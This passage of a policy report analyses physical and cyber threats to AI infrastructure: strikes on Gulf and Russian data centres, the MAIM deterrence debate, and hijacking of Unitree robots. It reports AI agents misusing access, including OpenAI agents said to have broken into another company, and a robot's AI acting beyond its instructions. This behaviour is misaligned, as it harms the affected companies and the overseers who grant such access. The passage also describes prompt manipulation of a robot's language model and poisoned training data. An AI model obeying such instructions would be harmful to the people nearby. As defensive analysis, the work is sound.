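| One | 50 per cent | One | Half the work has nowhere to run, and databases stop accepting changes |
| None | 0 per cent | None | Everything stops, and data with no copy elsewhere may be gone |

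Losing a second zone therefore does much more harm than losing the first. The databases stop because a single surviving copy can't detect whether the other two are destroyed or only out of contact. If it kept running alone, the copies might later contain, for example, different balances for the same bank account.

To survive the loss of two zones, the company would have to pay for three times the capacity it uses. Few would do that to guard against accidents. If each zone had an independent 1 per cent chance of a long outage in a given year, the chance that at least two of the three would have one is:

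3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.0003

That is about once in 3,400 years. But this calculation holds only if the failures are independent, and they aren't when one attacker chooses the targets. Iran hit two of the UAE's three zones. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* says this broke the standard recovery plans. AWS said in September that the damage had gone beyond what its multi-zone design could absorb, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026). AWS now lists the third UAE zone as affected too.

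Customers who had copies in another region did much better. AWS says most have since resumed work elsewhere, using backups or data they could still reach. Distance therefore gave more protection than having more buildings. This is awkward for governments that want important data to stay inside their borders, since a small country may have nowhere to put a data centre out of range of the same drones.

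Spare zones would help a chatbot much more than a training run, because a finished model can run in many places at once, while a large training run needs a single cluster. A developer that stores its checkpoints elsewhere would keep its progress after a strike, but it would need another cluster of the same size to continue, and companies rarely leave one idle.

### Did the strikes stop any AI or military work?

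Nobody has publicly identified an AI training run or a military system that the Gulf strikes stopped. AWS hosts the Maven Smart System, the American military's AI software for intelligence and targeting, but there is no public evidence that it depended on the damaged sites. Military users would have good reason not to disclose it if it had. Stargate UAE, the site that would matter most for advanced AI, was still under construction.

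The Russian case comes closer. On the night of 7 October, Ukrainian drones started a fire at a data centre in Sasovo belonging to Yandex, a Russian internet company similar to Google. Drones hit a second Yandex site in Kaluga on 9 October and a third in Vladimir that weekend. Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*, writes that Yandex has six data centres in Russia and that two of the three hit by drones shut down completely. The Sasovo site reportedly houses two of Yandex's three supercomputers for training AI models.

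The Associated Press said in the headline of its report, *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services*, that the strikes "derail AI research". This is plausible if the reports about the supercomputers are right, but Oleg Shakirov, a cyber policy researcher, told Politico that nobody really knew how bad the damage was. He expected the equipment to be difficult to replace, because Russia has to import most of it under sanctions while the whole world is trying to buy it.

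Ukraine attacked Russian data centres in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian ones, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, so stopping AI research may not have been the purpose. RUSI calls the Gulf attack the first use of physical force against a public cloud. That may be right, but it was probably not the first against a data centre.

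### When is a data centre a lawful target?

The law of war lets armed forces attack military objectives but not civilian property. The legal expert Kubo Mačák told Politico that a data centre counts as a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage (Antena 3's *De ce atacurile ucrainene asupra centrelor de date reprezintă o problemă gravă* summarises the interview in Romanian).

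A data centre that an army owns and uses for its operations will normally count as a military objective under the laws of war, while one that only handles shopping and bank payments will not. The hard cases are "dual-use" sites, where a cloud company runs military and civilian work in the same building.

Even if a site meets both conditions, the attacker must weigh the military advantage against the expected harm to civilians, and may not attack if the harm would be excessive. For a data centre, this could include harm to people in the building and to a hospital that loses its records. A cloud company can also move work to another region within hours, which reduces the military advantage of destroying any one site.

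An attacker often can't know enough to apply this test, because cloud companies don't publish lists of their customers or say where each one's work runs. Iran's Mehr News Agency's *سایه جنگ بر زیرساخت‌های هوش مصنوعی منطقه* avoids this problem by lowering the standard. It says that a data centre loses its civilian immunity once its computing serves military aims as well as the economy, which leaves out the need for a definite advantage and the limit on civilian harm. The IRGC's own explanation weakens its legal position, because an attacker who strikes a building to find out what it does can't have established beforehand that it was a military objective.

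Ukraine's strikes also look legally doubtful. Their reported aim was to disrupt Russian military planning and communications, which could justify attacking a building used for those purposes. But a senior official, speaking anonymously, told Politico that the Ukrainians wanted to show Russia they could respond in kind. Joseph Jarnecki, who co-wrote RUSI's commentary on the Gulf, thinks the attacks probably broke the law.

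A laboratory that trains advanced AI would be another hard case. Under the law, intended future use matters as well as present use, so a cluster training a model for an army might qualify as a legitimate target. A rival's guess that a commercial model might one day be useful in war would be a much weaker basis for an attack. In peacetime, the attacker would also need to justify using force at all, and self-defence is hard to claim against a model that is still being trained.

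### Should the most advanced clusters be abroad?

Before the war, American policy favoured building in the Gulf. In May 2025, President Trump announced agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia to build advanced AI data centres there, and two months later CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended continuing such partnerships with safeguards. Brookings, another Washington think tank, reconsidered the question in August 2026. It lists four concerns:

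- Concentration: one building may hold chips, software, training data and model weights that are all worth stealing or destroying.
- Jurisdiction: the host government may have the legal power to demand data or change how a site operates.
- Dependency: moving a large data centre is so expensive that the host could use it as leverage in a dispute.
- Physical exposure: the host may be unable to protect the site, whatever it has promised.

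The Brookings paper is a plan for nine months of research into which work American companies can safely do in which countries. It doesn't conclude that they should stay in the United States. Google's charitable arm is paying for the project, and Google itself builds data centres overseas.

Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, an analysis for the Middle East Institute, argues that Iran's attack failed in its main purpose. He thinks the Gulf still has the three things that made it attractive: government funds willing to spend tens of billions of dollars, cheap energy, and a location close to users in South Asia, East Africa and the eastern Mediterranean. A request from South Asia takes 25 to 40 milliseconds to travel to the Gulf and back, compared with 150 to 200 milliseconds for the American east coast.

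Soliman's argument from location is a reason to run finished models in the Gulf but not to train them there, since nobody is waiting for an answer during training. It is also weaker for AI than for many other services, because saving a sixth of a second in transit makes little difference when a chatbot takes ten seconds to compose an answer. Brookings is most worried about the clusters that develop the most advanced models, so the two analyses conflict less than they seem to. A company could serve Indian customers from Abu Dhabi and train its next model in Indiana, though it would still have to protect the copy of the weights in Abu Dhabi.

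Brookings and Soliman disagree more directly about defence. Brookings doubts that expensive protection would reliably stop long attacks by swarms of cheap drones. Soliman considers the defence of AI data centres "eminently feasible". According to figures he cites, 253 of the 5,208 drones and 150 of the 2,201 ballistic missiles that Iran had launched by 6 May hit something.

Those figures are less comforting for the owner of one building. About 4.9 per cent of the drones got through. If Iran sent 20 drones at a single data centre and each had that chance, the probability that at least one would hit is:

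1 − (1 − 0.049)^20 = 0.63

With 50 drones, it would be about 92 per cent. The average covers every kind of target, so a well-defended data centre might do better. But a power grid or an oil industry can lose one site and keep working, while a single hit may stop an AI cluster for months.

Soliman's prediction about construction has held up fairly well so far. He made it in May, before the ceasefire collapsed and AWS admitted that some data was permanently lost. In October, EnterpriseAM found that work on more than $100 billion of major AI projects in the Gulf had generally continued, though insurance costs had risen sharply. Microsoft announced in September that it would invest more than $10 billion in Gulf technology by 2030, and the first part of Stargate UAE is due to open before the end of 2026.

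New commitments are a better test than projects already under way, and the evidence on them is less encouraging. Tahir Gok, a consultant on data centres in the region, told EnterpriseAM that the boards of several international developers had become more cautious about further investment. Tom's Hardware cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had still not signed a lease for the Emirati campus, more than a year after the companies announced the project.

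The UAE seems to take the danger seriously. It is considering spreading the campus over many sites around the country instead of putting it all on 26 square kilometres in Abu Dhabi. That would make the campus much harder to destroy, but also harder to use as a single training cluster, because the sites would have to exchange enormous amounts of data over long distances.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

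Some strategists think states might attack data centres to stop a rival from gaining too much power through AI, and that threatening to do so could be useful. The best-known version of this idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They modelled the name on mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because both would be destroyed.

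The argument has five premises:

- A state that alone controlled superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task, could dominate all the others. If it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger.
- Rival states would see either outcome as a threat to their survival.
- They could find out about the project before it succeeded.
- They could then disable it.
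- Each state knows this, so none will risk a dash for superintelligence.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say this already describes the great powers' position. They expect sabotage to begin with spying and covert hacking that spoils a training run. If that failed, a state could move to open cyberattacks and finally to missiles. To prevent uncontrolled escalation, they want states to agree on what each step means, build data centres away from cities, and eventually inspect each other's projects.

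Critics have singled out the premise about detection. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and buildings are a poor guide to progress, because better algorithms can make up for a lack of hardware, as DeepSeek showed. A breakthrough might also come too quickly for spies to report it, research may be spread over many places, and more spying could itself cause alarm. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that deterrence needs a clear line that nobody may cross, and that the point at which AI starts to improve itself rapidly is vague and dangerously late.

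Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that a state doesn't need perfect information to deter a rival. A large AI project involves many people and a lot of equipment, so it would be hard to keep secret from a capable intelligence service. Linwei Ding's long theft from Google supports this point, since he had no training from a spy agency.

But imperfect information causes false alarms as well as missed ones. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in a given year that a rival really is about to build superintelligence. Suppose also that spies would notice 90 per cent of real attempts, and would wrongly report one in 10 per cent of the years without any. The chance that an alarm is correct is:

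(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.32

With these invented numbers, two out of three alarms would be false. A state that attacked on every alarm would mostly bomb ordinary research. Waiting for better evidence would avoid this but give a real project more time to finish.

A state could also protect its chips from a single strike by putting them underground or dividing the work among many buildings. But the largest clusters are very hard to hide, and others would probably notice the digging. Hendrycks and his co-authors also don't rely mainly on missiles, since hackers or a recruited employee could damage a training run wherever the chips are. This is a reasonable answer, but covert sabotage is a weak deterrent if the victim mistakes it for a software bug. Sabotage would also become harder as companies improved their security against theft, as the three authors want them to.

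Escalation is probably the most serious problem. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, criticises MAIM. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens to retaliate for an attack, MAIM threatens to attack first to stop a rival from acquiring a capability, so it resembles a preventive strike on a nuclear weapons programme. If the rival has nuclear weapons, bombing its data centres could start the war that MAIM was supposed to prevent.

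Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states would start with the mildest methods and keep data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill few people. This might limit the damage if the victim believes the attacker will stop there, but a government that has just lost its most valuable industrial site may not believe that.

The attacks of 2026 offer MAIM only limited support. They show that states will bomb data centres and that cheap weapons can close them for months. But Iran and Ukraine were each fighting an enemy that had already attacked them, and neither is known to have been trying to stop a dangerous AI project. The evidence from peacetime mostly concerns copying. A state that can steal or distill a rival's model has less reason to destroy it, at least until the rival is about to build something that it would be too late to copy.

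### Which resource would a rival attack?

MAIM is about stopping one project, while Clancy and Naugle's diagrams describe a slower contest in which each country tries to increase its own supply of the resources AI needs and reduce its rival's. Both countries have the same options, but their weaknesses differ. A country with plenty of chips may be short of power, and some resources take longer to obtain than others.

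Suppose a country has 100 chips but only enough electricity to run 60. If a rival destroyed 30 chips, it would not reduce the country's computing at first, because the remaining 70 are still more than the country can power. If the rival instead cut off the electricity for 30 chips, it would halve the country's computing. An attacker would therefore look for whichever of the scarcest resources takes longest to replace.

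Clancy and Naugle point out that many communities already resent data centres and the power and water projects that serve them, so a rival could use propaganda to encourage the opposition instead of attacking by force. This would cost much less than a missile and be hard to prove. The possibility of such propaganda also gives governments an excuse to dismiss local complaints as foreign interference, even though many people who object to a data centre next door have good reasons.

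The model leaves out data poisoning, tampered chips and improvements in efficiency, though Clancy and Naugle say future versions may include some of these. Efficiency is a large omission because if better methods halve the computing a country needs, it can lose half its chips and still do the same work. The paper also doesn't estimate how much retaliation would harm the attacker, which is the main thing a government would want to know before using any of these methods of attack.

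### Power lines and lone attackers

An attacker can also stop a data centre by cutting off its electricity at another site. Substations are often unguarded, and people have attacked them with fairly simple weapons. In April 2013, gunmen cut telephone cables near the Metcalf substation in California and then shot 17 transformers. The power company rerouted electricity and avoided a major blackout, but repairs cost about $15 million. In December 2022, gunfire at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, left about 45,000 customers without power, some of them for days. In December 2015, a cyberattack that the United States attributes to Russian military intelligence also cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours.

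None of these attacks was aimed at AI. Data centres normally have batteries and generators for short power cuts, but these did not help in the UAE after the fire department switched off the generators.

At least one person acting without state backing has tried to destroy a data centre. Seth Pendley, a Texan, planned to blow up an Amazon site in Virginia because he wrongly thought this would disable much of the internet. The FBI arrested him in April 2021 after an undercover employee gave him fake explosives, and a judge later sentenced him to ten years in prison.

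State-backed armed groups are much more dangerous. The Houthis, a Yemeni movement allied with Iran, have greatly increased their attacks on Saudi Arabia in 2026 and forced the kingdom to postpone its main investment conference. Saudi Arabia is building several large data centres within range of the weapons used in these attacks, though EnterpriseAM reports no Houthi strike on a data centre.

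## What could be done with hijacked robots?

Someone who hijacks a robot can disable it, make it hurt somebody or use it to watch the people around it. Robots have the same kinds of software flaws as other computers, but they can also sense and move, and they operate in homes, warehouses and police stations. Researchers have already taken over several commercial models. The mass attacks that defence researchers describe remain hypothetical, and the worst of them assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can perform any intellectual task a person can.

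Many newer robots run on physical AI, the industry's name for AI that controls machines. Chatbots learn mostly from existing text, but Fenkell (2026), head of policy at the data company Scale AI, told Congress that developers must collect thousands of hours of real-world data to train a robot. The robot keeps collecting data in use, and its maker often sends it software updates over the internet. An attacker who controlled the update service could send malicious software to every robot that accepts its updates.

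People can also gain access to fleets by accident. Rush Doshi, a China specialist who testified at the same hearing, described a software engineer who was building his own remote-control app for a robot vacuum from DJI, a Chinese company best known for drones. He got access to 7,000 other vacuums in 24 countries, including live video, sound and maps.

Shared software makes a disaster more likely even if the average loss stays the same. Suppose a company owns 1,000 robots, and hackers have a 1 per cent chance of hijacking each one this year. The company should expect to lose:

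1,000 × 0.01 = 10 robots

Suppose a company has 1,000 robots, each with a 1 per cent chance of being hijacked in a given year. If every robot ran different software, the company would lose about ten in a typical year and would almost certainly never lose 100. If a single flaw let attackers hijack all of them, the company would have a 99 per cent chance each year of losing none and a 1 per cent chance of losing all 1,000 at once.

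### RAND's "robotics insider threat"

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds et al., 2025), a RAND paper for policymakers, calls a hijacked robot a "robotics insider threat". Like a dishonest employee, the robot is already inside the building and expected to be there. The paper suggests that humanoid robots might attack people at home, self-driving cars might cause collisions, and large drones might crash into crowds. It does not cover robots that an enemy state builds and uses in war.

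The researchers sort the possible harm by who is responsible and how bad it gets:

| Attacker | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile states | Stalking or threatening leaders, staff and their families | A continuing campaign of violence | An insurgency by people, AI and robots | General warfare by people, AI and robots |
| Organised groups | Stalking or threatening opposing groups | A series of assaults | A terror campaign by people, AI and robots | Several mass-casualty attacks |
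| Individuals | Stalking people and their families, or extorting money | Occasional assaults | One mass-casualty attack | None listed |

The table covers only the consequence term of the risk formula and gives no probabilities, so a stalker with a hijacked drone gets as much space as a robot war. The stalker is much easier to imagine, because he needs only one machine and would be less likely to be hurt or arrested than if he followed his victim in person. Vermeer and colleagues also imagine AI agents that hijack robots for paying customers, so he would need no skill.

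To show the scale of the problem, the paper compares worldwide projections of robots and AI users with the size of the US federal workforce, and warns that the machines will vastly outnumber the officials who oversee them. This comparison is not very useful, because many of those robots will be in other countries, and a regulator doesn't need one official per machine, just as the police don't need one officer per car.

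### The attack on the ports

The paper's most detailed scenario is an attack on the neighbouring ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Robots, self-driving vehicles and drones carry explosives to the hundreds of oil and gas storage tanks there. Other self-driving vehicles block the roads to keep emergency services out, and autonomous locomotives block the railway.

About a million people live or work nearby, and the blasts, fires and chemicals would put them all at risk. The attack would also damage a significant part of the country's petroleum refining and distribution, and disrupt a third of its container shipping. Repairs might be slow, because by then robots may have replaced many of the people who knew how to do them, and nobody would trust the robots to do the work.

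The attackers would still need to get explosives and load them, which they can't do over a network unless they have hijacked robots capable of doing it for them. They would also have to take over several kinds of machine, probably from different makers, so a single flaw would not be enough. If they had an independent one-in-two chance with each of the four kinds in the scenario (robots, road vehicles, drones and locomotives), they would get all four only one time in 16:

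0.5⁴ = 0.0625

They might not need all four. Iran and Ukraine closed data centres with their own drones. But hijacked machines are already in the country and belong to somebody else, which makes an attack harder to see coming and harder to trace.

A smaller version of the scenario is much more plausible. An attacker who could make one company's self-driving cars stop in place might block a city's roads without explosives or unusually capable AI.

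AGI matters to the full scenario because coordinating thousands of different machines would otherwise take many skilled people. AGI might also find the flaws needed to hijack the machines. Vermeer and colleagues worry most about robots that can move around easily, have skilful hands and carry enough computing power to run AGI on board. They warn that a single software update could put millions of such robots under an enemy's control. They also consider that the AI itself might be the attacker, acting beyond its instructions.

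Experts do not agree on when AGI will arrive. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has predicted that it could come before 2030, but some surveys suggest it may be further off.

### Design, security and law

Vermeer and colleagues arrange the defences in a pyramid. Safe design is at the bottom. A robot that breaks down should go somewhere harmless, such as the side of a road, and a person should monitor dangerous work at crucial points. Security is in the middle and covers physical tampering as well as hacking. Law is at the top and includes making manufacturers liable for harm, setting compulsory standards and banning the most dangerous uses. They suggest, for example, that governments could ban civilian robots from carrying weapons.

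They then give nine example policies for mobile robots:

- Keep AGI out of the software that controls them, and use narrower AI built for navigation and the task.
- Forbid AGI to write or download control software unless a person authorises and supervises it.
- Block wireless signals from anyone except authorised controllers.
- Limit speed, range of motion and torque, or turning force, in some uses.
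- Allow software updates only when the robot is at rest and plugged into an authorised charging station.
- Give authorised people an encrypted wireless link so that they can take control.
- Fit receivers that obey keep-away signals from aircraft or from sites such as oil refineries.
- Fit safe-shutdown receivers, so that a malfunctioning robot avoids people first and critical infrastructure second, then goes to a safe place to wait for repair.
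- Make robots announce their location and status to those nearby.

Updating robots only by wire would close off one way of hijacking them while they work. It would not help if an attacker had corrupted the update at the maker's end, as happened with LiteLLM, because the robot would receive the malicious version through the cable. Wired-only updates might also delay an urgent fix for a robot that spends days away from its charger.

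The policies also conflict with each other. One would block most radio signals, while four others would require new radio equipment, and each receiver is another target for attackers. Someone who could fake a keep-away signal might stop a port's robots without hijacking any. A location beacon would help a guard check that an approaching robot is harmless, but could also help a thief find the robot.

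Limits on speed are simpler, and physics makes them quite effective. The energy of a moving robot is:

Energy = ½ × mass × speed²

A 41-kilogram humanoid walking at 2 metres per second has 82 joules of kinetic energy. Halving its speed cuts that by three quarters, to about 20 joules. A speed limit only works against a hijacker if weak motors or gears impose it, since someone with full control of the software could switch off a software limit. A hacked vacuum cleaner can also do much less harm than a hacked humanoid, and Vermeer and colleagues argue on similar grounds for leaving out any sensor, arm or processor that a robot doesn't need.

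They think the rules should depend on the place. In their view, robot vacuums should usually be allowed in homes and offices, but not in the Oval Office or a military command centre, where the risk of spying far outweighs the labour saved.

Vermeer and colleagues think the benefits of robots will probably outweigh the risks in most settings, and that existing security practices could reduce those risks if companies applied them properly. They find few restrictions, if any, that would make people safer without an economic cost, because the abilities that make a robot dangerous also make it useful. Bans would also be hard to enforce, since companies could evade their purpose while technically complying.

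They still want governments to set up institutions for robot safety now, like those for aviation, while designs are cheap to change. That seems reasonable for basic security, which would be worth having even if AGI never arrived. Expensive restrictions are harder to justify when they are based on a scenario whose probability nobody has estimated. Philanthropic donors, some of whom also fund work on catastrophic risks from AI, helped pay for the research, though RAND says donors have no influence over its findings.

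### What researchers have done to real robots

Most of the public evidence concerns Unitree, a Chinese company that sells four-legged robots and humanoids. Its cheapest humanoid costs about $6,000, according to Doshi, so universities and security researchers can afford one.

On 20 September 2025, researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a Bluetooth flaw that gave an attacker complete control of Unitree's Go2 and B2 quadrupeds and its G1 and H1 humanoids. They said that a hijacked robot could find others within Bluetooth range and take them over automatically. Their published demonstration only made a robot restart. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reported that this was, as far as the magazine's editors knew, the first major public attack on a commercial humanoid.

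Makris and Finisterre had contacted Unitree in May, but it stopped answering in July. On 29 September, nine days after the disclosure, Unitree said it had finished most of the fixes and would send them out soon. Makris had already found a way into an older model, the Go1, that let outsiders see through its cameras and control it. According to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw*, Unitree said of the Go1 case that hackers had illegally obtained the keys to another company's cloud service, which the discontinued robot used.

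In August 2026, Olivier Laflamme published two more ways to take full control of the G1. He had spent about three months on the robot, which costs about $20,000. One of his attacks again worked over Bluetooth and could pass from robot to robot, but Laflamme tested this on only two robots in the same room, according to *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026).

How far such an attack would spread depends mainly on how close together the robots are. Suppose each hijacked robot takes over one more every ten minutes. In a warehouse where they are all in range of each other, one robot becomes 64 in an hour:

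2⁶ = 64

An attack that spreads from one Unitree robot to another cannot spread in a town that has only one. Worldwide sales of humanoids were an estimated 16,000 in 2025, so most places still have too few for the attack to spread, although a university laboratory may have several.

Unitree handled this disclosure much better. It closed a gap in its cloud service that had let strangers take over other people's robots, and paid $5,000 to Laflamme, who described working with the company as close to ideal. Flaws in the robot's own software take longer to fix, and as of 27 August no version had been confirmed to fix them, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026).

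Laflamme says an attacker could use a G1 to spy through its camera and microphone, or switch off the software that stops it bumping into people. The robot weighs about 41 kilograms, so a collision could injure a child. He was describing what full control would make possible, and none of these researchers reported anyone using the flaws to hurt people.

Accounts also differ on what data Unitree's robots send and where it goes. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, the founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, found that they sent data to servers in China without telling their owners, and said the data could include sound, video and maps. Doshi told Congress that the humanoids do this every five minutes. Unitree says its robots work offline unless the owner connects them, and then send only basic data, such as serial numbers and the robot's condition, to servers in Singapore or the customer's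 own region. An independent recording of the traffic from current models could settle at least where the data goes.

It is not clear that Unitree's robots are less secure than other companies'. Mayoral-Vilches says researchers focus on them mainly because they are cheap and easy to buy, so they would find more flaws in them even if all robots were equally insecure. The flaws also don't show that Unitree put them there for the Chinese government. Makris wasn't sure whether they were intentional or careless, and thought both equally bad. Carelessness may be the bigger problem for an owner, because any attacker who finds the flaw can use it.

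Police forces are among the owners who should worry. Makris warned that police in Nottinghamshire, England, were testing one of the vulnerable models and had ignored his attempts to contact them. Matthew Malchano of the American robot maker Boston Dynamics lists five American police and public safety agencies that have recently adopted Chinese robot dogs. As a short-term measure, Mayoral-Vilches suggests turning off Bluetooth and connecting the robots only to an isolated network.

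### Manipulating the AI inside a robot

An attacker who can manipulate the AI directing a robot may not need a flaw in the robot's ordinary software. Vermeer and colleagues expect that attackers may be able to compromise future robots by sending them malicious instructions as well as malicious code. A language model that plans a robot's actions could turn a harmful request into physical movement, whereas a chatbot would only produce text.

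There is some early evidence for this. Malchano told Congress about a reported flaw in a Unitree cloud service for language models that could make a robot carry out arbitrary commands. He also cited a conference talk about manipulating an AI model to gain remote control of a humanoid robot. He didn't say how often either attack worked or under what conditions, so his examples show that such attacks are possible but not that they are reliable. One of Laflamme's attacks on the G1 also went through its chatbot, although the weakness was in the ordinary software around the model. He says an intruder could replace the robot's vision model with an altered one, which would change how the robot interprets its surroundings.

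Fenkell is more concerned about the data used to train robots. He estimates that China owns about 90 per cent of the robotics training data for sale, based on an internal estimate by Scale AI, which sells training data itself. He also says China produces the data for 60 per cent less than American companies can. He warns that buyers risk poisoned data and backdoors. The poisoning experiments on language models make this worth investigating, but Fenkell gives no example of a poisoned robot dataset. His source for the danger of backdoors is a news story about a different problem, involving a DJI vacuum cleaner.

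### What Congress heard

Fenkell, Malchano and Doshi testified on 17 March 2026 before the House of Representatives' subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection, at a hearing about DeepSeek and Unitree. The fourth witness was Michael Robbins, who runs AUVSI, a trade association for makers of robots and drones.

| Witness | Employer's interest | Main claim | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|
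| Fenkell | Scale AI sells data for training AI | Reliance on Chinese robot data is a risk to critical infrastructure | Mostly the company's own estimates |
| Malchano | Boston Dynamics competes with Unitree | Buyers can hardly rule out tampering by a robot's own manufacturer | Published flaws, and Unitree's links to the state |
| Robbins | AUVSI's members include Boston Dynamics | Cheap Chinese robots could become Trojan horses in American infrastructure | Published flaws, Chinese law, and the collapse of American drone makers |
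| Doshi | A university and a think tank employ him | Chinese law makes it impossible for Unitree to be independent of the state | The text of the laws, and Chinese hacking of American infrastructure |

Three of the four witnesses work for organisations that could gain if Congress restricted Chinese robots or paid for American ones. Malchano was fairly frank about this. He said Boston Dynamics' robot dog, Spot, dominated sales to researchers from 2020 to 2022, but cheaper Chinese models, especially Unitree's, have since taken over that market. Nobody from Unitree testified, nor did the researchers who had found the flaws.

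Doshi's legal argument was the strongest part of the case, and it doesn't depend on any particular flaw. The Chinese laws that can make a data centre tenant help the state also cover robot makers, and he says companies aren't allowed to tell anyone when they have helped. The state could therefore order a company that can update robots remotely to use that access on its behalf. No witness cited a case in which China had ordered a robot maker to spy or sabotage, but secret orders might never come to light.

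Other evidence was less relevant to hijacking than it sounded. Doshi and Robbins said that Chinese intelligence had used lidar, a sensor that maps its surroundings with laser light, to map or try to map an American military site in the Philippines. The case shows that such maps are valuable, but the spies were using the sensor deliberately, so it doesn't show that commercial robots leak them. Robbins also described footage of the Chinese army firing a rifle from a Unitree robot dog. The footage is a good reason to treat the technology as military, but an army can put a gun on almost any robot it owns, so it is weak evidence of what someone could do with a hijacked one.

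Malchano called the published research on Chinese robots "one-off studies" and said he knew of no comprehensive government study, which weakens some of the bolder claims. He asked Congress to have the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency do one. Such a study would also help American buyers who have nothing against Chinese products but want to know which robots are safe.

Robbins (2026) testified again on 21 April, to the House science committee's subcommittee on research and technology. He repeated much of his argument about security and said more about manufacturing. China installed 276,288 industrial robots in 2023, while the United States installed 37,587. He asked for federal help to get more American factories to use robots, and backed the American Security Robotics Act, which would stop federal agencies buying ground robots from hostile countries.

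Robbins wants more robots from trusted makers, whereas Vermeer and colleagues worry about capable robots regardless of who makes them. If American companies replaced every Chinese robot in the country with one of their own, the Chinese government would no longer have legal power over the robots' manufacturers, but hackers would still have the same number of robots to attack.

### What the United States restricts

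The US government went further than a ban on federal purchases. On 28 July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment it considers a threat to national security, after a group of security agencies convened by the White House decided that the robots posed an unacceptable risk (FCC, 2026). The FCC has to approve most electronic devices before anyone can import or sell them, and new models of anything on the list can't get approval, which keeps them off the American market.

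According to Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List* (2026), the definition of advanced robotic devices covers robots that move on the ground, operate at a distance from a person, weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms) with their docking station, and have a sensor, a network connection and software to control them. It excludes fixed factory arms, medical robots and most road vehicles. A robot counts as foreign unless its maker builds it in the United States and American parts make up more than 65 per cent of the cost of its components, a threshold that rises to 75 per cent in 2029.

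The rule applies to every foreign country, though lawyers widely understand it to be aimed at China, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026). It also covers robot vacuums and lawn mowers. As part of its case, the government cited an incident in which somebody remotely accessed thousands of foreign robots, reportedly as many as 7,000, in American homes (National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*, 2026). This sounds like the incident involving the engineer with the DJI vacuum. If so, the figure is misleading, because those 7,000 vacuums were spread over 24 countries.

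Foreign companies can apply for an exemption if they disclose their ownership and suppliers and present a plan to move production to the United States. The first exemption went to Husqvarna, a Swedish maker of robotic lawn mowers, on 9 September, according to Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward For Manufacturers* (2026). By 26 October, seven companies had exemptions, including firms from India and South Korea but none from China. The requirement for a plan to move production suggests that the policy is partly about jobs and industry, since moving a factory doesn't make its robots harder to hack, although it would make tampering by a foreign government harder.

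The list already included drones. The FCC added all new foreign-made models and their critical components in December 2025, according to Mondaq's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Made Drones and Critical Components to the Covered List*. Pillsbury (2026) reports that the FCC has since proposed to stop further imports of "military-grade" foreign drones that it had already approved.

For ground robots, the ban covers only new models. Companies can still import and sell models the FCC had already approved, and owners can keep using them, according to DLA Piper's *FCC adds foreign-made power inverters and advanced robotic devices to Covered List* (2026). Unitree says its main existing products are still authorised but future ones may not be, and some analysts expect the ban to slow American research (Ma, 2026, *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions*). Americans can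 therefore probably still buy the G1, in which researchers keep finding flaws, but not a redesigned successor, even if it is safer.

The FCC will let approved robots receive software updates until at least 1 January 2029, according to Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks*. If it doesn't extend that date, robots still in use could stop getting security fixes, which would make them easier to hijack.

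Beijing accused the United States of protectionism, according to Scripps News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026). On 30 November, Beijing announced its own export controls. From 29 December, Chinese companies will need a licence to export certain legged robots with possible military uses, including some that can move at 20 kilometres an hour or more.

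Reports differ on how many humanoids China's export controls affect. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) describes advanced humanoids as the main target. CNA's *China imposes export controls on certain robots, Unitree shares plunge* says the rules exempt certain one- and two-legged robots from the hardware limits, which could leave many humanoids out. Chinese companies made 97 per cent of the humanoids shipped in the first three quarters of 2026. Few of these work in factories yet, and Unitree has sold thousands to researchers.

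China's export controls could block some robots that the American ban allows into the United States. An American company may still be allowed to import Unitree's B2, one of the four models with the Bluetooth flaw, but the robot is fast enough that Unitree will need a Chinese licence to export it from 29 December.

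## How do AI systems change the threat?

AI makes human attackers more dangerous by doing skilled hacking for them. It also creates a new kind of insider, because companies give AI agents (models that carry out tasks by operating computers) wide access to their systems. An agent can misuse that access even if nobody tells it to. Evidence of both changes came in 2026 from government tests of hacking ability and from OpenAI's own agents, which broke into another company in July.

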